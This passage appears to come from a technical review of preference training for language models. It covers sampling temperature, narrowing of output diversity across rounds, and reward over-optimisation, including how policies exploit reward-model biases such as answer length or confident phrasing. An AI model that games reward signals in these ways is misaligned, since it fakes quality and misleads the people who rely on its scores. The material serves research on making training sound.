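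In 2023, Xiong and colleagues tested trained policies at deployment temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. The gold reward was highest at 0.7 for every policy, although one policy did about as well at 1.0. This result does not show which temperature produces the best preference pairs.

The best deployment temperature can also depend on the training method. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), a DPO model wrote better summaries as the temperature fell, while a PPO model wrote worse ones. The paper suggests this is because the PPO model was trained at a temperature of 1.0. An experiment that varies the data-generation temperature should therefore test all the resulting policies at the same deployment temperature, and preferably repeat the test at others.

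### Choosing a temperature

Because the best value depends on the model, the number of answers and the labeller, a developer has to measure it. Most of the work needs no training:

1. **Sweep.** Take a few hundred prompts from the next round and sample answers at, for example, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. Use the same number of answers per prompt and the same cut-offs as in the real round, since both affect the result. The prompts need not match the round's mix of difficulty perfectly if the theory in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) is right. It predicts that the best single temperature for solving a problem at least once in K attempts stays nearly the same when harder questions get more weight.

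2. **Count distinct answers.** Ignore trivial differences in wording, and for mathematics compare the methods as well as the final results. Also count answers that break off or turn into nonsense. Rule out temperatures at which many prompts yield only one or two distinct answers, and those at which broken answers are common.

3. **Inspect the score spread.** Record the average score, the best score and the gap between the answers that would form a pair. A useful temperature raises the best score or widens a small gap without relying on broken rejected answers. Read some of the highest-scoring answers at each temperature, because a reward model can overrate unusual text.

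4. **Check labeller agreement.** Have the labeller judge a sample of pairs twice with the order of the answers reversed, and have a second labeller or a person judge them too. Agreement near 50% means that the answers are too alike or the labeller is too weak. Agreement near 100% may mean that the pairs are too easy to teach much. If the labeller is itself a language model that samples its verdicts, its own temperature matters as well. *IRPM* (2026), which trains such a model, found that a low temperature made its sampled judgements too similar to learn from, while a high one made the scores noisy.

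5. **Train on the finalists.** If two or three temperatures remain, train a policy on data from each and compare the results at the same deployment temperature. Short runs can mislead here, since Zhuang and colleagues warn that a temperature that looks best early on can lead to collapse later.

6. **Repeat each round.** Start from the previous value and sample the same prompts again. If the policy now writes fewer distinct answers at that temperature, its distribution has narrowed, and a slightly higher temperature may help. If the increase adds only broken answers, a further increase will not help, and new variety has to come from other prompts, older answers or other models.

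## How repeated rounds narrow what the model writes

Even with a perfect labeller and unlimited data, repeated rounds concentrate the policy on fewer answers, because each round applies the same preferences to a distribution that already reflects them. A policy that produces fewer distinct answers each round may therefore be optimising its objective correctly.

### The same reward, applied again

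With a fixed reference model π₀, the best policy is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this optimum is unique for each prompt. A second round with the same reward and reference therefore has the same optimum, and cannot improve on a policy that has already reached it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that as training continues, the KL penalty can come to dominate the loss and the updates shrink. Its remedy is to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy, as many iterative methods do at the start of every round.

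Replacing the reference changes the result. If T is the number of rounds and the reward stays fixed, the successive optima are:

π₁ ∝ π₀ × exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ × exp(r/β) = π₀ × exp(2r/β)

π_T ∝ π₀ × exp(T × r/β)

The last line is also the optimum of a single round with a penalty of β/T, so ten rounds at β = 0.1 act like one round at β = 0.01. The penalty keeps each policy near the previous one, but nothing limits the total distance from π₀.

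Suppose π₀ writes answers A and B equally often, and A's score is higher by β. Each round then multiplies the odds of A by e, about 2.7.

| Rounds | Share of A | Entropy (nats) | Two samples differ | Eight samples include both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.58 | 39% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.37 | 21% | 64% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.19 | 9% | 32% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.09 | 4% | 14% |

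Entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is, and it is zero when the policy always writes the same one.

A reward gap of β can be a very weak preference. With β = 0.1, the Bradley-Terry model says that people prefer A only 52.5% of the time, yet after four rounds the policy writes it 98% of the time. A stronger preference needs only one round to have this effect. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* calculates that if 80% of people prefer one of two equally likely answers, the best policy at β = 0.1 writes it 99.9999% of the time. The same happens with two synonyms if people slightly favour one of them.

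In practice, each round stops short of the optimum, and the reward changes between rounds. If each round has its own reward, the exponent becomes (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/β, so the labellers' shared preferences add up while their disagreements partly cancel. In a self-rewarding loop, the score sharpens along with the policy, which speeds up the narrowing. The equivalence also covers only the final optimum, which two routes can reach through different policies. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resetting the reference improved results on a summarisation task, so resets can be worthwhile despite the extra narrowing.

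### Why the loop stalls

After four rounds in the example, 96% of sampled pairs contain the same answer twice, so the policy learns nothing from them. Long answers are rarely identical, but as they become more similar, their scores get closer and the labels become unreliable, as also happens when sampling at a low temperature. Halving the spread of the scores also halves what the developer gains by picking the best answer.

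Under the exact formula, a rare answer that is better than the rest gains share every round, but with sampling it can be lost. As Shu and colleagues note, the chance that N samples all miss an answer of probability p is (1 − p)^N, so eight samples miss a 1% answer 92% of the time. While the answer goes unseen, training raises the probability of other answers and lowers its own. Once its probability has fallen to 0.1%, eight samples miss it 99% of the time. Model collapse removes rare text in much the same way. Shu and colleagues also show that longer training on a stored set of answers cannot make up for an answer missing from the set.

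*Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) examined a stalled loop that used SPIN, a method that always treats a human-written answer as chosen and the policy's own answer as rejected. With Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, the log-probabilities of the generated answers hardly changed between rounds after the first and stayed far from those of the human answers. GPT-4o-mini also rated about 30% of the generated answers as equal to or better than the human ones, so SPIN's fixed labels were often wrong.

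The method changes both the labels and the loss. A stronger model decides which of the two answers is better. A small trainable component adds noise to the reference model's logits for the rejected answer. It learns to shrink the gap between the two answers' implicit scores, while the policy learns to widen it. This keeps the loss high enough to drive further updates. When GPT-4 compared data generated by the resulting Zephyr model with data from the baseline, the new method's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 29.4 percentage points.

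Yang and colleagues blame the stall on the large difference between the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers, which they say makes the loss small from the start. That does not follow from their formula, because the policy and the reference are identical at the start of a round, so the loss is 0.69 however far apart the two probabilities are. A more likely cause is that human and generated text are easy to tell apart, so the loss falls quickly without much improvement in the answers. Their measurements show a stall, but they are only indirect evidence that the answers became less varied, because they compare one round with the next rather than several answers to one prompt.

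### Measuring variety

The entropy of a policy's answers to a prompt x is:

H = −Σ π(y|x) × log π(y|x)

A developer can estimate the entropy of a model's answers by averaging −log π(y|x) over sampled answers, but this counts rewordings and nonsense as variety. Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, then computes the entropy of the groups. *Intent Factored Generation* uses a language model to decide which answers belong together. With n samples, the semantic entropy estimate cannot exceed log n (2.71 for 15 samples), so comparisons need equal sample sizes.

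A simpler way to measure diversity is to count distinct answers. A developer can count the different final results for mathematics problems, or the different sets of tests that programs pass. A related measure for prose, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-word sequences by the total number.

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU computes this score for each answer against the other answers to the same prompt, then averages the results. A high value means that the answers repeat each other's wording. Answers with a low value may still make the same point in different words.

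For tasks with a checkable result, the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. From n attempts of which c are correct, the standard estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 3 correct attempts out of 30, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 72%. For graded scores, best@k is the average of the highest score among k attempts.

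A policy that is more accurate on a single attempt can solve fewer problems over several attempts if its answers vary less. Suppose one policy solves half of all problems every time and the rest never, while another solves each problem 30% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the first solves 50% and the second 30%. With ten attempts, the first still solves 50%, but the second solves 97%.

### Accuracy rises while variety falls

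Ting Wu and colleagues reported in 2024 that repeated self-improvement could raise a model's accuracy while the diversity of its answers fell. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Yang Yue and colleagues that showed the same pattern in reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k. It also cites a result that longer training can partly extend the set of problems a model solves.

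Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of variety in *Vector Policy Optimization*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and sampled 30 answers per question. They counted two answers as distinct if they earned different scores on the parts of the task, and an answer as competent if it earned at least half of the maximum score. Vector Policy Optimization (VPO) is their own method.

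| | Starting model | GRPO | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers among 30 | 4.04 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Distinct and competent | 0.88 | 1.09 | 2.44 |
| Best score of 3 | 0.310 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Best score of 30 | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.832 |

After GRPO, drawing 27 more answers gained almost nothing. The damage was clearer on a maze task, where a model trained with GRPO scored 0.432 with either 3 or 30 attempts, while the untrained model rose from 0.341 to 0.714. These were single continuous runs with a fixed reference, but the KL penalty coefficient was only 0.001. By the formula above, that permits as much narrowing as a hundred rounds at 0.1.

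### Separating variety from the KL penalty

A higher sampling temperature leaves the policy's preferences as they are. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* changes the objective instead. The KL penalty contains two terms:

β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β × H(π, π₀) − β × H(π)

The first, the cross-entropy H(π, π₀), is large when the policy writes answers that the reference model finds improbable. The second rewards the policy's own entropy. The standard objective gives both the same weight. The proposed method, soft preference learning, keeps β for the first and gives the second its own weight α. The best policy becomes:

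π ∝ π₀^(β/α) × exp(r/α)

Setting α = β gives the usual result. When 80% of people prefer one of two equally likely answers, α = 1 makes the policy write that answer 80% of the time. Raising α above β acts like a temperature on whole answers, so unlike a token-level temperature, it keeps them in the same order of probability.

The experiments trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral models using the method's DPO-style loss. On the hardest school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts per problem, the method beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO at a raised temperature by 4%. It needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. These margins are uncertain because the hard problems were only part of a sample of 200. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

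The formula also implies that repeated rounds would narrow what the model writes only up to a limit. With α = 2β, answer A in the first example would rise to 62%, 68%, 71% and 72% over four rounds and never pass 73%. But each round would halve the influence of the starting model's log-odds, including its preference for fluent text over nonsense, so the reward would have to supply that preference instead. The experiments trained each model only once, so they do not show whether this happens.

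### Rewarding a set of answers

VPO rewards variety only where it helps with the task. It needs a reward with several parts, such as one score for each test of a program. The policy writes three answers in one sequence, so each can depend on the earlier ones. VPO then draws 100 random weightings of the parts, takes the highest score among the three answers under each weighting, and uses the average of these scores as the reward for the whole set.

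Suppose a task has two parts. Answer A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1), and a compromise C scores (0.6, 0.6). With equal weights, C scores 0.6 while A and B each score 0.5, so ordinary training moves the model towards C alone. Under VPO, a set containing only copies of C scores 0.6, a set containing only copies of A scores 0.5, and a set containing both A and B scores 0.75, because one of them does well under any weighting.

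Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested whether a higher temperature could achieve the same. They sampled 30 answers per question from policies trained with GRPO and VPO at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.5. On MuSiQue, the best score rose by about 0.02 for both, so VPO's lead stayed near 0.08. GRPO scored 0.788 at its best temperature, below VPO's 0.847 at its worst. On EUREQA, a chain-reasoning task, the lead shrank from 0.034 to 0.014, which is within the spread of the results, so a higher temperature may have closed most of the gap there.

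GRPO did better than VPO on programming problems when each had a single attempt. It also did better on UltraFeedback, the test closest to ordinary preference training, where the five parts of the reward almost always agreed, so there were few trade-offs to cover. On that test, VPO scored 0.700 with one attempt, compared with 0.741 for GRPO, and 0.776 with 50 attempts, compared with 0.779.

### Choosing an approach before writing

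An identity explains why *Intent Factored Generation* samples the plan at a higher temperature than the answer:

H(answer) = H(plan) + H(answer | plan) − H(plan | answer)

The last term is the part of the plan's variety that does not show in the answer. Sampling the plan at a higher temperature adds variety to the answers as long as they follow the plan. If the temperature for the answer is too high, the answer stops following the plan, and the last term cancels the gain.

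On 182 recent programming problems, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 26.4% within ten attempts when sampled directly and 30.2% with plans. On single attempts, planning lowered the result from 18.7% to 16.5%. These differences are only seven problems and four, so they are suggestive at best. The form of the plan had a larger effect on MATH, where single-attempt accuracy was 60.0% without a plan, 70.5% with a dense summary of each step and 35.3% with a one-word plan. In the DPO experiment, adding plans improved 5 of 14 measures of text quality and worsened 5, mostly those for toxicity, because greater variety brought back some of what preference training had removed.

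Gurung and colleagues make the training data more varied. One of their methods, GROOT, has the model build a tree of possible approaches to a problem and follow different branches. The other, verbalized sampling, has it list approaches with estimated probabilities. The model then writes a solution for each approach and learns to produce that solution from the problem alone. This is supervised fine-tuning, not preference training, but both require choosing which answers to collect.

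The model was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, trained on programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts and tested on equally hard problems from two other benchmarks. In every row except the last, the training data contained only correct solutions.

| Training data | Samples per problem | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary sampling | 4 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
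| Ordinary sampling, temperature 1.5 | 64 | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| GROOT | 4 | 1.4% | 15.5% |
| Verbalized sampling | 4 | 1.8% | 17.5% |
| Verbalized sampling, wrong solutions only | 4 | 1.1% | 14.8% |

Four planned attempts per problem helped more than 64 sampled at high temperature. Even wrong solutions helped, apparently because they taught the model to try other approaches. Solutions that a 235-billion-parameter model wrote by ordinary sampling also helped less than the small model's own varied ones. When all the models could write longer answers, pass@64 was 13.4% with the larger model's solutions, compared with 20.1% for GROOT and 22.8% for verbalized sampling.

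Later training can undo part of the benefit. After reinforcement learning, pass@64 rose to 18.0% for the GROOT model but fell to 16.0% for the other model. With a second base model, Nemotron, the starting data affected only how quickly reinforcement learning reached its final level. A developer who trains in rounds would probably need to collect varied answers in every round.

### When narrowing is the aim

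Preference training is meant to make some answers rare. A pretrained model can produce insults, false statements and text that ignores the request, and losing them lowers every measure of variety. In the MuSiQue experiment, GRPO removed two thirds of the distinct answers, most of them not competent, while the number of competent ones rose slightly, from 0.88 to 1.09. Favouring the majority's choice can also filter out labelling mistakes, as a vote would, when those mistakes are random. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* notes that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that much of this disagreement was probably random error.

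A developer can check whether narrowing was useful or harmful by looking at the answers that disappeared. This involves sampling answers from the starting model, finding those that have become much less probable under the current policy, and having them rated by people or by a labeller that was not used in the training. If nearly all are poor, the narrowing was useful, but if many are good, the loop is discarding answers that may be needed later. The number of distinct answers above a fixed standard of quality is a better measure to track from round to round than entropy, which can rise because of garbled sentences as well as good alternative methods.

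On checkable tasks, the developer can also compare pass@k for the starting model and the current policy. If the current policy scores higher at k = 1 but lower at large k, as happened with GRPO in the maze, it has lost solutions that the starting model could still find. The task must be hard to guess, because a model that picks at random among four options finds the right one within ten attempts 94% of the time.

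Some questions have no single right answer. If a survey found people split 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% over the best way to reduce income inequality, a model that gave the most popular answer 99% of the time would almost never give the answers that the other 45% preferred. For a question of fact, the same concentration on the correct answer would be welcome. The two kinds of prompt therefore need separate measurements, because a gain in accuracy can hide a loss of legitimate views when the results are averaged.

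## How reward over-optimisation arises and how large it is

Over-optimisation requires an imperfect labeller, whereas repeated rounds would narrow what a policy writes even with a perfect one. As training raises the proxy reward, part of the increase comes from better answers and part from errors in the score. Depending on the kind of error, further training either fails to improve the answers or makes them worse.

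### Selecting on a noisy score

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, shows the effect in its simplest form. Suppose each answer has a true quality V, and its score contains an error X that has nothing to do with quality:

proxy = V + X

If true quality V and error X are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the proxy has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 raises the proxy by 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of this gain, and true quality rises by only 1.25.

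| Answers drawn | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the expected quality of an answer with a given proxy score is:

expected V = proxy × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

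So if the error has three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the gain is real. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The same share of the proxy gain is real however many answers the developer draws, so a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. The noise makes selection less efficient, since an exact score would have gained 1.77 with 16 answers, and it makes the proxy overstate the improvement. But it never makes further selection harmful, so a decline in quality must come from some other kind of error.

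### Measuring how far selection goes

Comparing best-of-n with training requires a common measure of how far each moves the policy, and researchers usually take the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, it has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the starting policy's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n makes that answer n × u^(n−1) times as probable, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The formula is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers. It gives 1.8 nats for best-of-16, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10.0 for best-of-60,000.

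The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. If a policy writes only two answers, equally often, the true divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is therefore least accurate for a policy that has already narrowed to a few answers.

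Reward tends to grow with the square root of the KL divergence. For normally distributed scores, raising the average by m standard deviations requires a divergence of at least m²/2 nats, so a divergence of K nats can raise it by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Doubling this maximum gain takes four times the divergence. For this reason, Gao and colleagues express their results in terms of d = √KL.

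### Errors that make quality fall

True quality can fall when the reward model's errors grow along with its score. Training moves the policy towards answers that the reward model's comparisons barely cover. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how superficial features that used to accompany quality come to dominate the score of such answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to add points for length without limit. A policy trained on its scores will then keep lengthening its answers after the extra words stop helping. Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

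Preference datasets are also biased towards length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones, so a reward model can learn length as a stand-in for quality.

Newer reward models still have this problem, though sometimes in reverse. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the one that led a major benchmark at the time. For each school mathematics problem, they compared a wrong solution of about 180 words with a correct one of about 170 words, and then with the same correct solution padded to about 480 words. The padding should have made no difference, but it affected the scores of all five models. An older model did no better than chance at ranking the short correct solutions above the wrong ones, but usually ranked the padded ones above them. Several newer models, whose developers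 had tried to remove the preference for length, penalised the padding instead, so a short wrong solution could score higher than a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues also found that putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training a policy on such scores encourages it to sound certain whether or not it is right.

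An error can also do harm without favouring bad answers on average, if it is larger for them. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses problems where every answer is right or wrong. Suppose that the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, best-of-n first improves accuracy and later reduces it. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly:

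n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

With a gap of 1.5 between the means and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the turning point, n*, is about 90 answers. Reducing the larger standard deviation to 1.25 raises n* to about 66 million. A modest change in the reward model's quality can therefore determine whether a developer would ever draw enough answers to reach the turning point.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad answer can slow reinforcement learning even if it scores below the best one. If the bad answer scores above the policy's current average, training first makes it more probable, and the policy can stay near it for a while before finding a better one.

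### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the score is reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that it cannot do so if the score's error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. In that case, for any target reward and any KL divergence limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within that limit.

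The proof constructs such a policy by making very high-scoring answers slightly more common. Suppose the starting policy produces a score above x with probability 1/x³, and a new policy behaves the same way 99% of the time but draws the other 1% of its answers from the starting policy's answers that score above 1,000. Those answers average 1,500, so the average score rises by about 15, while the KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.15 nats. If the new policy instead draws one answer in 10,000 from those that score above 100,000, the average rises by the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. With an exponential tail, where the probability is exp(−x), either change raises the average by about 10 points and produces a divergence of about 10 nats.

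If these scores come from errors, the answers are no better than before, and nearly all of them are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They add that only some high-reward policies have this outcome, so training would not necessarily find one.

Errors do much less harm when they have light tails and are independent of quality. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because the error X is independent of the quality V, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of quality. Quality therefore improves as much as it would with an exact reward and the same β, although the policy moves further from the reference model.

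Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed, with no heavy tail. Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. They did not rule out that a stronger search would find worse cases, and a light-tailed score is only indirect evidence of a light-tailed error.

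Kwa and colleagues conclude that the declines seen in practice probably come from errors that depend on quality. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but it has a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average quality and is absent for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these ordinary answers with large errors, so beyond some point a stricter threshold stops improving quality. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality approaches 0, the starting average, as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because the best of the ordinary answers need the smallest errors to pass the threshold, but the improvement stops in either case.

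Heavy tails affect best-of-n less than they affect a policy under a KL penalty, because best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as probable. The first policy in the example made some answers ten million times as probable. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the growth of the best-of-n reward when the probability of a score above x falls like exp(−x^θ). The bound grows as (log n)^(1/θ), which is the square root of log n for normal scores (θ = 2) and the square of log n for a heavy tail with θ = 0.5. The reward can therefore become large, but it stays finite for any n.

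### The laws of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Measuring over-optimisation directly would take a very large number of human judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as chosen. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy using best-of-n and PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold reward throughout.

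The gold reward first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The gold reward is zero for the starting policy. The fitted constants α and β describe the initial gain and how quickly it wears off. Their values differ between the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000. It then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a fit to data already seen. The second formula cannot hold close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

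The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats.

| Answers drawn | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
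| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat around its peak. In this example, drawing 16 answers gives 90% of the greatest possible gain, and drawing 1,000 instead of 150 loses only 5%. A developer who does not know exactly where the peak is therefore loses little by stopping early.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward equals β × d. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 7.4, or 55 nats, and the reward there is 1.48. If a better reward model lowered β to 0.15, the peak would move to d = 20, or about 400 nats, and the reward would double to 3.0. Because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, a small error in either constant can make the predicted stopping point badly wrong.

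Gao and colleagues found their formulas empirically, but the first one can be derived in a simple case. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by their length L, measured in standard deviations from the average, while their true quality is aL − bL². Quality then rises with length up to a point and falls after it. Training that gains the most reward for a given KL divergence raises the average of L by √2 × d and leaves its spread unchanged. Average quality therefore changes by √2 a × d − 2b × d², which has exactly the form of the best-of-n law. Many other reward-model errors could produce a similar curve, so the fit does not identify the cause.

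### What changes the size of the effect

With larger proxy reward models, the gold reward was higher and peaked later. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every model size, while β fell steadily as size increased. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons clearly improved the results, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

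Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation, though the comparison covered only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from better answers and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward, so a divergence budget measured for one method does not apply to the other. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. A KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence but did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

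Results also vary a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy had only 12 million parameters.

| Answers drawn | Selected answer | Proxy | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

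The correct answer was selected from ten draws but not from a hundred. The gold model also erred, scoring the pothole above the sponge. The laws describe how far a proxy departs from another reward model, but not how far that model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this omission as the main limitation of their work.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the rise and fall with open models. They also flipped 25% of the labels, since human annotators often disagree about that much. Their best-of-n tests stopped at 12,500 answers per prompt, or 8.4 nats, and generating and scoring these for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 processors. Their PPO runs sometimes passed 150 nats. In practice, the compute needed to sample answers limits how far best-of-n can go, while reinforcement learning can go much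 further.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the KL penalty. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

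Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after one pass over only a quarter of the data, and further training made them worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately. IPO was the most resistant to over-optimisation, and its largest policy showed little or no decline. IPO's loss is smallest when the gap between the implicit scores of the chosen and rejected answers equals a fixed target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

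Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore confirms the rise and fall but does not show which law DPO follows.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that over-optimisation arises because different policies can fit the same preference pairs equally well. Suppose a reference model writes answers A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the data compare A with B twice, with each winning once. The DPO loss is smallest whenever training has changed the log-probabilities of A and B by the same amount. An unchanged policy meets this condition, but so does one that writes A and B 1% of the time each and C 98% of the time, even though no labeller has judged C. In a small artificial task with a single preference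 pair, all three methods shifted much of the policy's probability to sequences that were not in the data.

A reward model may also score an unseen answer wrongly, but a developer can query it and have people check the answers it scores highly. In DPO, the error directly affects what the policy writes. The usual training statistics are of little help in detecting over-optimisation, since for DPO and SLiC neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit score showed much relation to the win rate. Win rates improved as the probability of the chosen answers began to fall but declined once it had fallen too far, so that probability was not a simple guide either.

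Length explained part of the over-optimisation. The implicit scores of weaker models followed length more closely than those of stronger models. But a version of DPO that corrects for length also over-optimised, so other shortcuts must have contributed too.

### How much optimisation the data can support

The laws of 2022 relate reward to divergence, but they contain no formula for the effect of more comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as:

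√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. If K is far below log M, the developer has information about people's preferences that the policy is not using. If K is far above log M, the policy is moving further than the comparisons can guide it.

The theorem describes an idealised world with a fixed collection of possible answers. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each suits a given prompt with probability p. The pairs for comparison are fixed in advance, without knowledge of the rewards. The starting policy chooses among suitable answers without knowing their rewards either. In this world, the average gain of any policy is at most:

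σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof has two parts, and the first concerns the KL budget. Under the starting policy, the reward of the selected answer is no more spread out than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality then limits the gain from K nats of KL divergence to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The smallest value of this bound is σ√(2K), the same limit as for shifting a normally distributed score.

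The second part uses the number of compared answers instead of the budget. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels contain no information about any others, so choosing an answer that was never compared gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared answers suit a given prompt. Even someone who knew their exact rewards could only pick the best one, and the best of that many normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

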